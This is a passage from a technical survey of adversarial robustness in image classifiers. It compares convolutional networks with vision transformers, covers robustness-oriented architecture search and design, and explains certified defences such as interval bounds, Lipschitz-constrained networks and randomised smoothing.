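| ResNet | 23.5 | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% |
| ViTAE | 23.2 | 75.42% | 33.22% | 29.67% | 40.02% |
| ResNeXt | 9.1 | 87.12% | 42.66% | 15.07% | 13.64% |
| ViT | 9.8 | 78.76% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% |
| VGG | 14.7 | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% |
| PVTv2 | 12.4 | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% |
| CvT | 19.5 | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% |

ResNet beat PVTv2 by 7 points under the norm used in training but lost to it by 30 under l1. The same reversal appears between ResNet and ViTAE and between ResNeXt and ViT. The networks in each of these two pairs have similar numbers of weights, so size does not explain it. But the two families overlap in robustness. VGG, one of the oldest convolutional designs, did twice as well as ResNet under l1, and CvT, a transformer, did worst of all 20 networks.

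The l1 and l2 figures come from PGD alone and are probably too high. Under l-infinity, each network's score was 7 to 11 points lower with AutoAttack than with PGD. That difference is too small to explain a 30-point gap unless PGD fails much more often on some networks than on others.

Liu, Tang and colleagues proposed that the better transformers generalise to new attacks because more of their weights are close to zero. They relied on a bound for linear classifiers in which adversarial training adds a term of roughly

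εΘ × d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

to a measure of how badly a classifier may overfit. Here Θ is a limit on the p-norm of the weights, d is the number of pixel values and n the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, the factor involving d is about 55 when p is 2, but only 1 when p is 1, and limiting weights by their 1-norm tends to leave most of them near zero. PVTv2 and CoAtNet, another transformer with convolutions, did have the most weights near zero.

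The theory does not explain the reversal well, even setting aside that these networks are not linear. The extra term reflects an l-infinity attack, which can shift a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An l1 attack can shift the score only by ε times the largest weight, which Θ limits regardless of image size. The bound therefore favours networks with many near-zero weights under l-infinity attacks, but PVTv2 did worse than ResNet under those attacks.

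### The same recipe on ImageNet

Transformers usually need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, so ImageNet is a fairer test. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ViTs and ConvNeXts with the same methods against l-infinity changes of 4/255. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers, including GELU activations and splitting the input into patches. They tested the networks with AutoAttack under the l-infinity norm, the l2 norm with a budget of 2, and the l1 norm with a budget of 75.

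They also tested two networks that Bai and colleagues had trained, a ResNet-50 and a transformer. The ResNet-50 is evidently the GELU version, since its scores nearly match those published for that version. Under l-infinity attacks the two networks were again nearly tied, with the ResNet-50 at 35.54% and the transformer at 36.56%. The transformer did much better under l2 attacks (41.40% against 18.16%) and l1 attacks (21.82% against 3.90%). The dependence on the norm is therefore not limited to CIFAR-10 or to a weak attack, and the two networks are about equally robust only to the kind of change they saw in training.

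Singh and colleagues included an "isotropic" ConvNeXt to see whether self-attention is the cause. It cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks, as a ViT does, but uses convolutions instead of self-attention. The small versions of the two models each have about 22 million weights.

They also varied the stem, the part of the network that first reads the image. A patch stem processes each patch separately in one operation. A convolutional stem instead uses a few layers of small overlapping filters that shrink the image step by step, and it adds few weights. Basic training started from random weights and ran for 50 passes over the training data with light augmentation. Full training started from an ordinarily trained network and ran for 300 passes with heavy augmentation.

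| Training and stem | Network | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, patches | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Basic, patches | ViT-S | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| Basic, convolutional | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 33.5% | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| Basic, convolutional | ViT-S | 34.4% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| Full, patches | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Full, patches | ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
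| Full, convolutional | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| Full, convolutional | ViT-S | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

This is the cleanest comparison of self-attention with convolution. Under l-infinity, the two networks differ by at most 2.2 points in the table, while full training adds 12 to 14 points to each. Under the other norms, the transformer has a large lead in only one setting, and either a convolutional stem or full training almost eliminates it. So at this size, self-attention itself does not seem to protect a network against attacks in norms it did not train on.

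The stem matters much more under l2 and l1 attacks. With full training, replacing patches with convolutions added about 13 points under l2 and 12 to 13 under l1. Singh and colleagues called the reason an open question. Shao and colleagues had found the opposite effect in networks trained without adversarial examples. Putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 cut its accuracy at an attack budget of 0.001 from 39.8% to 27.7%, and they attributed the drop to fine detail that the convolutions had learned to use. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such detail, which may be why convolutions at the input do no harm in adversarially trained networks.

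### The gap between families

The standard ConvNeXt, which shrinks the image in stages, was somewhat more robust than the ViT against l-infinity attacks. The table compares versions with convolutional stems. The small versions were trained for 300 epochs, the medium for 50 and the large for 250.

| Size | Network | Weights (millions) | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
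| Small | ViT-S | 22.8 | 48.08% | 50.40% | 26.68% |
| Medium | ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 | 52.42% | 50.88% | 25.64% |
| Medium | ViT-M | 39.5 | 48.80% | 50.56% | 28.12% |
| Large | ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| Large | ViT-B | 87.1 | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

At similar size and with the same training, convolutional networks lead vision transformers by 1.4 to 3.6 points under the norm used in training, and by 4 to 5 points with patch stems. Early reports had instead put transformers ahead. In the large size, however, ViT-B leads by 7 points under l2 and 9 under l1, so transformers keep some of their advantage against other norms with matched training.

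The training recipe affects robustness more than the choice between the two families does. Singh and colleagues list three ViT-Bs with patch stems, from different teams or recipes, with l-infinity scores from 43.02% to 53.50%. The recipe probably also explains much of the gap between ResNet-50, at about 33% to 36%, and the small ConvNeXt, at 49%. With basic training and a patch stem, ConvNeXt-T scored 37.1%, only slightly more than ResNet-50.

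*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that vision transformers "remain as vulnerable as CNNs to adversarial attacks". This conclusion fits the l-infinity results but is too broad for attacks under other norms.

### Larger networks

The most robust ImageNet networks come from both families. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 highest-ranked networks on RobustBench's l-infinity list for ImageNet in February 2025. They include ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, Swin-L, a transformer, smaller versions of both, and three networks built from one or the other. The paper compares ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L with a ResNet and a ViT on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255.

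| Network | Family | Weights (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The 20-point range reflects differences in size and training as well as architecture, since ResNet-101 is less than a quarter the size of Swin-L and was trained for a shorter time with a different optimiser. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are nearly the same size and had similar training, differ by 2.2 points, and some of that gap could be chance in a test on 1,000 images. Their smaller versions are even closer in the results that Singh and colleagues collected, where ConvNeXt-B scored 55.82% and Swin-B 56.16% after training with the same number of passes through the data and the same number of attack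 steps.

Networks with similar robust accuracy can classify the same picture differently. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the four networks would confidently assign to different classes, and collected 1,008 of them across all six pairings. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's labels matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each answer matched exactly one network in the pair. An architecture closer to human vision would have scored above 50%, but neither the transformers nor the convolutional networks exceeded it by more than 1.3 points.

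## Architectures searched for or designed for robustness

ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXts were designed mainly for high clean accuracy. An architecture chosen for its robustness might do better, and several groups have looked for one, either by automated search or by changing one part of a network at a time. On ImageNet, the best-controlled result is a gain of 9 points over a ResNet-50 of the same size. Gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller, and less than half a point near the top of the leaderboard.

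### A search that rewards robustness

An architecture search tries designs from a fixed set, scores each one, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Designing a whole network this way would take too long, so most searches design only a small group of layers, called a cell, and stack copies of it to make the network.

Cubuk and colleagues had found the same power law for adversarial error in very different networks, but they also searched for a design that made fewer errors. They used reinforcement learning, in which a controller proposed a cell and its reward was the resulting network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255. Each candidate trained for only 10 passes through 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with half the images in every batch attacked. They then enlarged the best candidate and trained it for 100 passes through 45,000 images.

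For comparison, they ran a second search that rewarded only clean accuracy. When they used PGD to attack the training images, the network from the robust search had 17% higher accuracy under PGD at 8/255 than the one from the second search. It had fewer weights (3.5 million compared with 4.9 million), so size does not explain the gain. The more robust network scored 50.1%, so the other scored about 33% if the 17% means percentage points, or about 43% if it means a proportion.

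Mądry's wide network, which has a standard architecture, scored almost the same, at 50.0%. The network from the search was much more accurate on clean images, at 93.2% compared with 87.3%, but the architecture may not be the reason, because Mądry's group trained only on attacked images. These tests also predate AutoAttack, which lowers the score of Mądry's network to 44.04%.

Cubuk and colleagues also examined 9,360 candidate architectures from a version of the search that used one-step attacks in training. Robustness was strongly related to clean accuracy but only weakly related to the number of weights. Among candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack spanned a range of 22 points, but the standard deviation was only 2.6 points, so most were about equally robust and a few were much better or worse.

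### RobNet

Adversarially training thousands of separate networks takes a lot of compute. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) instead used a one-shot search, which trains a single large network containing all the candidates. Their cell had 14 possible connections, each of which could hold a convolution, a direct copy, both or neither, giving about 268 million designs. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they switched off a random selection of these operations and adversarially trained the rest. They then extracted 1,000 smaller networks from the large one, trained each for three more epochs, and attacked them with PGD.

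The average accuracy under attack was 50.3%. Most networks were close to this, but many did far worse. Networks with more connections tended to be more robust. Guo and colleagues took the 300 most robust and the 300 least robust networks, and a linear classifier given only which operations were present in each network put 98.7% of them in the right group. But more connections usually mean more convolutions and therefore more weights, so some of the added robustness may come from size.

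They used these results to design a family of architectures called RobNet and compared it with standard networks. Every network in the table was given the same adversarial training and attacked with 100-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.43% | 46.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.72% | 47.46% |
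| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.42 | 85.69% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.79% | 52.57% |

RobNet-free is the only network here whose cells can differ from one another. To find it, Guo and colleagues discarded candidates whose internal values changed a lot when an attacker altered the image. It was 5.1 points more robust than DenseNet-121, with fewer weights and the same clean accuracy. Size had a much smaller effect. RobNet-large-v2 has nearly five times as many weights as RobNet-large but was only 1 point more robust.

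This is fairly good evidence that design can add about 5 points on CIFAR-10. But the test used only PGD, and AutoAttack lowered scores by 7 to 11 points more than PGD did, depending on the network, in Liu, Tang and colleagues' comparison of 20 architectures. RobNet-free's lead over ResNet-50 also varied by dataset, from 8.4 points on SVHN to less than 2 on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

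### Every network in one search space

A search tests only some of the available designs, so it can miss the best and the worst. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a standard set of designs. The designs differ in their cell, which has six connections, each with one of five operations: a convolution with filters one pixel wide, a convolution with filters three pixels wide, averaging over neighbouring values, a direct copy, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many compute the same thing, which leaves 6,466 distinct networks. Every network had the same ordinary training, with 200 passes over the data.

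Jung and colleagues used four attacks, with l-infinity budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They plotted the range of scores at each budget and took the growing gap between the average and best networks as evidence that architecture affects robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the highest score was 69.24% under the fast gradient sign method, 58.85% under PGD and 54.02% under the adaptive PGD from AutoAttack. These scores may belong to three different networks.

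The clearest comparison is between 408 networks with exactly the same number of weights. Their accuracy, averaged over all attacks and budgets, ranged from 21% to 40%. The most robust networks mostly applied convolutions in sequence. A single convolution directly from the cell's input to its output seemed to make a network easier to fool.

Changing the design can therefore nearly double this average, even with the same size and training. But the average includes very small budgets and weak attacks, so it does not show that any of these networks resists a strong attack at 8/255. Some of the worst designs may also classify clean images poorly, which would lower their scores under attack.

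A design's advantage also did not carry over well to other datasets. Jung and colleagues tested the same designs on CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. Under the one-step attack, designs that ranked high on one dataset tended to rank high on the others. Under attacks with many steps, the correlation between the rankings was close to zero or negative.

Accuracy under a one-step attack was also a poor guide for searches. Jung and colleagues ran four search methods on their results, scoring networks by their accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at 1/255. The best method found networks that averaged 69.10% under that attack, almost the highest possible score, but only 23.18% under adaptive PGD. When the same method searched for clean accuracy instead, the networks it found scored 18.74% under adaptive PGD.

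### A search without adversarial training

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, tried to find a network that is robust after ordinary training alone. They avoided adversarial training during the search because it could hide the effect of the architecture. Their search was evolutionary: it made random changes to the best CIFAR-10 network so far and looked for improvements in this score:

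score = 17 / (16/C + 1/A)

C is clean accuracy, and A is accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 on the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Valentim and colleagues chose this one-step attack partly because a stronger one would probably have reduced A to nearly zero for every candidate, leaving almost no differences in A for the search to select on.

In early experiments, the search sometimes produced networks that gave almost every image the same label. Such a network is hard to fool on the few images it gets right, so Valentim and colleagues added a penalty for these networks.

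The search started from NSGA-Net, which came from an earlier search that did not consider attacks. The table compares NSGA-Net with the best network the new search found. Accuracy under attack again counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary | One step | 39.73% | 47.88% |
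| Ordinary | PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |

The new design gained 8 points under the attack that guided the search, but almost none under PGD. Valentim and colleagues acknowledged that it would be misleading to call the network robust. After adversarial training, it did worse than NSGA-Net, the design it had started from, even though it has 26.72 million weights and NSGA-Net has 3.37 million. It classified 33.96% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues suggested that the larger network may need different training settings.

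NERO-Net did better under the l2 norm, which neither the search nor the adversarial training used. At a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained version scored 70.98% under two of AutoAttack's attacks, compared with 60.79% for NSGA-Net. Comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks also found larger differences between architectures under norms not used in training.

### Rebuilding ResNet-50

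Networks found by search differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature made them more robust. Other researchers have changed one feature at a time. In 2021, Huang and colleagues studied the depth and width of WideResNet-34-10, whose blocks form three stages that work at successively lower resolutions. They found that making the last stage shallower improved robustness, even though it left the network with fewer weights. Combining their best depth with their best width made the network less robust than using the best width alone.

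Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. To separate the effects of design and size, they kept most of them close to ResNet-50's 26 million weights. They then built RobArch-S by adding the most useful changes to ResNet-50 one after another. The table shows the results under a 10-step PGD attack at 4/255, after a fast form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack.

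| Change, added to those above | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in the four stages, instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 57.35% | 33.33% |
| Convolutions split into two groups | 57.98% | 33.94% |
| Wider stem that shrinks the image less | 57.82% | 34.86% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.57% | 36.61% |
| SILU instead of ReLU | 62.04% | 39.48% |
| One normalisation layer removed from each block | 62.27% | 39.88% |

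Peng and colleagues made some layers narrower to make room for new parts. Squeeze-and-excitation is an add-on that strengthens or weakens each filter's output depending on the whole image. The added depth and the smooth activation function helped most, at 2.9 points each.

They then gave RobArch-S and two larger versions full adversarial training, using another group's settings for ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2. XCiT, a family of transformers, held the ImageNet record at the time.

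| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.87% | 34.96% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 70.17% | 44.14% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46 | 74.04% | 45.24% |
| RobArch-M | 46 | 71.88% | 46.26% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 68.41% | 38.14% |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 73.44% | 48.94% |

RobArch-S was 9.18 points more robust than ResNet-50 with the same number of weights and the same training settings. It also beat WideResNet-50-2, which has 2.6 times as many weights. This is strong evidence against the idea that architectures become equally robust after the same adversarial training. Peng and colleagues chose the architectural changes using ImageNet's validation images, which also supplied the 5,000 images for the final test. The measured gain may therefore be slightly too high, but this could hardly account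 for 9 points.

Part of the gain comes from comparing against ResNet-50, an old network. Against XCiT networks of the same size, RobArch led by only 1.0 to 2.4 points, and the XCiTs were more accurate on clean images. RobArch also took several of its features from RegNet, a family of networks designed for clean accuracy. After the fast training, a RegNet with 39 million weights scored 40.15% under PGD, about the same as RobArch-S and 1.9 points below the 46-million-weight RobArch-M.

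Changing the training can affect robustness as much as all six design changes together. The ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues trained with ReLU scored 26.41% under AutoAttack at the same budget, 8.6 points below the ResNet-50 in this table. Training can also reverse the ranking of two designs. After the fast training, ConvNeXt-T scored 10.51% under PGD, a third of ResNet-50's score, which Peng and colleagues attributed to the optimiser and learning rate. After Singh and colleagues' basic training, ConvNeXt-T scored 37.1% under AutoAttack, slightly more than ResNet-50.

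### Design rules that depend on the dataset

In a second study, *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) reduced their findings to a few rules and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as well. One rule concerns the ratio of width to depth, which is the number of filters in a stage's main convolutions divided by its number of blocks, averaged over all stages except the last. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 filters and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in these stages, which gives an average of 32. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were deeper and narrower.

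Another rule is to use stems with overlapping filters. Replacing ResNet-50's stem with non-overlapping 4-pixel patches raised its accuracy under PGD from 30.59% to 31.68%. When the patches overlapped as much as possible, accuracy rose to 33.20%. Singh and colleagues found that overlap also improved robustness in ConvNeXts and vision transformers.

Some design rules found on CIFAR-10 did not hold on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues had found that densely connected networks were more robust, but dense connections gave no clear benefit in the RobArch experiments. Earlier work had found that squeeze-and-excitation made networks less robust on CIFAR-10, but it made them more robust on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues attributed this disagreement to the factor by which squeeze-and-excitation compresses its information. Small factors improved robustness on CIFAR-10 too, and only very large ones reduced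 it.

Applying all the rules raised AutoAttack accuracy by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet, but by only 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The improved versions of ResNet-101 and WideResNet-101-2 are evidently the same networks as RobArch-M and RobArch-L, with identical scores of 46.26% and 48.94%, so the ImageNet results are not fully independent of the earlier ones.

### The gain near the top of the leaderboard

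RaWideResNet-70-16 is a WideResNet-70-16 rebuilt by these rules. On RobustBench it has a robust accuracy of 71.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69% for the ordinary version that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained. Both networks used 50 million synthetic images, and their clean accuracies are almost identical. Peng and colleagues' methods included adversarial training with images from diffusion models, so the two recipes were probably similar. But different teams trained the two networks, and a small difference in settings or a different random start could account for the 0.38-point gap.

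Peng and colleagues also compared the two designs directly, at a lower level of robustness. The rules raised the accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 under AutoAttack from 65.02% to 66.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.77% to 38.73% on CIFAR-100, so a gain of about 1 point is plausible for a network of this size.

On ImageNet, the rules also helped a large network, raising WideResNet-101-2 from 42.00% to 48.94%, although it is several times as large as ResNet-50. The starting design probably matters more than size. ResNet-50 and its relatives shrink the image by a factor of four before their main stages, while WideResNets for CIFAR-10 keep it at full size at first, which leaves little for one of the most useful changes to improve.

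A better architecture may also help less when there is more training data, because both could prevent some of the same errors. Nobody has tested this directly by training both versions of WideResNet-70-16 on increasing numbers of images. Better synthetic images raised the ordinary version's robust accuracy 4.58 points above the previous record, about 12 times the difference between the two designs on the leaderboard.

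## Networks with proved robustness

Every robust accuracy reported so far is the share of images on which known attacks failed, so a better attack could lower it. Some networks instead have a mathematically proved score, which no attack within the budget can lower. On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the best proved score in a carefully tuned comparison was about 35%, less than half the attack-tested record of 73.71%. Ordinarily trained networks score 0% at this budget, so the proofs show that networks can differ greatly in robustness. They are less useful for comparing architectures, because robustness is much easier to prove for some designs than for others.

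### What a certificate proves

A certificate for an image is a distance r and a proof that the network gives the same answer for every input within r of that image. The proof covers all of those inputs, including the ones an attack would not try. Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which r is at least ε.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog can have a valid certificate for "dog", so misclassified images don't count towards certified accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the stated norm and budget, so an l2 certificate doesn't guarantee robustness to rotation, for example.

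Better attacks cannot overturn a correct certificate, but a programming or rounding error can make a certificate incorrect. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code of one certified method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 budget of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

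Katz and colleagues proved that deciding exactly whether a network is robust around an image is NP-complete for common networks with ReLU activations, so the computation can become impractical as the network grows. Most methods therefore use a faster check. If an image passes, the network is certainly robust around it, but the network may also be robust around images that fail. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack.

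### Bounds passed through the layers

One way to get a certificate is to calculate the range of values that each layer can produce when the input stays within the budget. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the output of ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. If y were the correct class's score minus another class's score, this would prove that the other class can never overtake it.

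These intervals are exact, but the intervals computed for larger networks are usually too wide. Suppose one unit computes a = x₁ + x₂, another computes b = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer subtracts b from a. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4 for the difference. But a − b equals 2x₂, which only ranges from −2 to 2. The method treats a and b as independent although both contain x₁, and the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

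In 2018, Wong and Kolter used a tighter bound. They enclosed the set of outputs the network can reach in a larger convex set, which has no dents or holes. Finding the worst point is much easier in the convex set than in the original. If even that point has the right label, the network is robust.

For an ordinary network these bounds are usually too loose to certify anything, so researchers use the bounds in training. Interval training minimises an upper limit on the loss, rather than the loss on an attacked image as in adversarial training. It calculates this limit from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. This adjusts the weights so that the intervals stay narrow.

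Training with tighter bounds often gives worse networks. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise. The best methods are therefore still based on plain intervals, but several make the resulting loss less strict. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on a PGD example.

Mao and colleagues compared such methods on a single architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network. They tuned each method carefully and corrected errors in earlier code, which alone raised the certified accuracy of interval training on CIFAR-10 from 52.85% to 55.99% at a budget of 2/255. In the table, "Adversarial" is a recent form of adversarial training, and all budgets are in the l-infinity norm.

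| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.51% | about 0% | 95.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 93.90% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 89.18% | about 0% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
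| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

For adversarially trained networks, a low certified score can be misleading. On MNIST, the attacks failed on 95% of images, but the verifier could prove almost nothing. The "about 0%" is a rough estimate because Mao and colleagues tried to certify only the first ten test images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and certified none. Even if a fifth of the network's answers were provable, ten such attempts would all fail about 11% of the time.

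Loose verification bounds explain little of the low scores of networks trained to be provably robust. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy is between 35.41% and 36.02%, so a perfect verifier could raise its proved accuracy by at most 0.61 points. The adversarially trained network with the same architecture did better under attack, at 42.48%. Training for easy proofs evidently reduces robustness somewhat and clean accuracy a lot.

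Certified robustness also depends on the dataset. The same architecture and method certified 93.90% of MNIST images for perturbations of up to 0.3, but only 35.41% of CIFAR-10 images for perturbations of up to about a tenth of that size. Binarised MNIST was also easier to certify than the original digits.

The networks also tended to fail on the same images. Six certified training methods all failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 MNIST test images against perturbations of up to 0.3. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared almost none. All six methods used the same architecture and training images, so this does not show that those images would be hard for every network.

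### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly as its input changes. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. For a classifier, the output here is the list of class scores from which it picks the highest.

Suppose an attacker changes an image by an l2 distance of r. The list of scores then moves by at most Lr. The most damaging use of this movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount, Lr/√2 each, which narrows the gap between them by √2 × Lr. The label cannot change until the whole gap, or margin, has closed, so the certified radius is

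radius = margin / (√2 × L)

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the radius is 0.57, slightly more than the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The calculation needs only the scores from a single run of the network.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is limited. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

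Every standard network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, but finding it is hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit that is usually far too high. If each of ten layers can stretch a change by a factor of 2, the product is 1,024, even if the ten layers together never stretch any change that much. Designers therefore give every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at 1 or below.

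A layer can meet this limit by shrinking everything, but then the margins shrink too. Orthogonal layers avoid this because their matrices rotate or reflect the input without changing any lengths. One way to get such matrices is to add a penalty during training, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal and so loses the strict guarantee. Another is to compute the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) uses a rescaling that takes less computation, guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and gives nearly orthogonal matrices after training.

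Other parts of the network have to change as well. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards negative values, so many of these networks instead sort their values in pairs, which keeps every value. Self-attention has no Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies its input by weights computed from that same input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by this method at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The difference is in how easily robustness can be proved, since transformers and convolutional networks were similarly robust under attack when Singh and colleagues gave them the same adversarial training.

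For l-infinity budgets, *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) proposes replacing the network's ordinary units. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so an attacker can change the sum a lot by changing every input slightly. A unit in an l-infinity-distance network instead outputs the largest difference between any input and the corresponding learned value. If no input changes by more than ε, the output cannot change by more than ε either. The same holds for every later layer.

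Each class score therefore changes by at most ε, and the gap between two scores by at most 2ε. The network is robust whenever its margin is greater than 2ε, so a margin of 0.8 certifies robustness to l-infinity changes smaller than 0.4. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) adds that a large enough network of this kind can approximate any function that meets the same Lipschitz limit. Such networks are hard to train, however, because the largest difference depends on only one input at a time, so most weights get no gradient. The developers of the original version therefore trained with a smoother distance.

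### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a base classifier of any architecture. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker must move the image to change that label.

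Suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". These copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. Nothing is known about the base classifier, so the proof has to assume the arrangement that helps the attacker most. In that arrangement, a flat boundary separates "cat" from everything else, and the attacker heads straight towards it. For 90% of a normal distribution to lie on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the centre. The attacker therefore has to move the image by 1.28σ before "cat" loses its majority. In general,

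radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability of the top class and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the l2 radius is 0.64. A longer version of the formula also uses the runner-up's probability and can give a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. This leaves a chance, typically set at 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong. The sample size also caps the radius. With 10,000 copies and an error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ. At σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.8, so no image can have a certificate at a budget of 1. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by letting the noise level vary between images.

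Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is heavy, since that is half the range from black to white. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a separate network in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together count as the base classifier in the formula.

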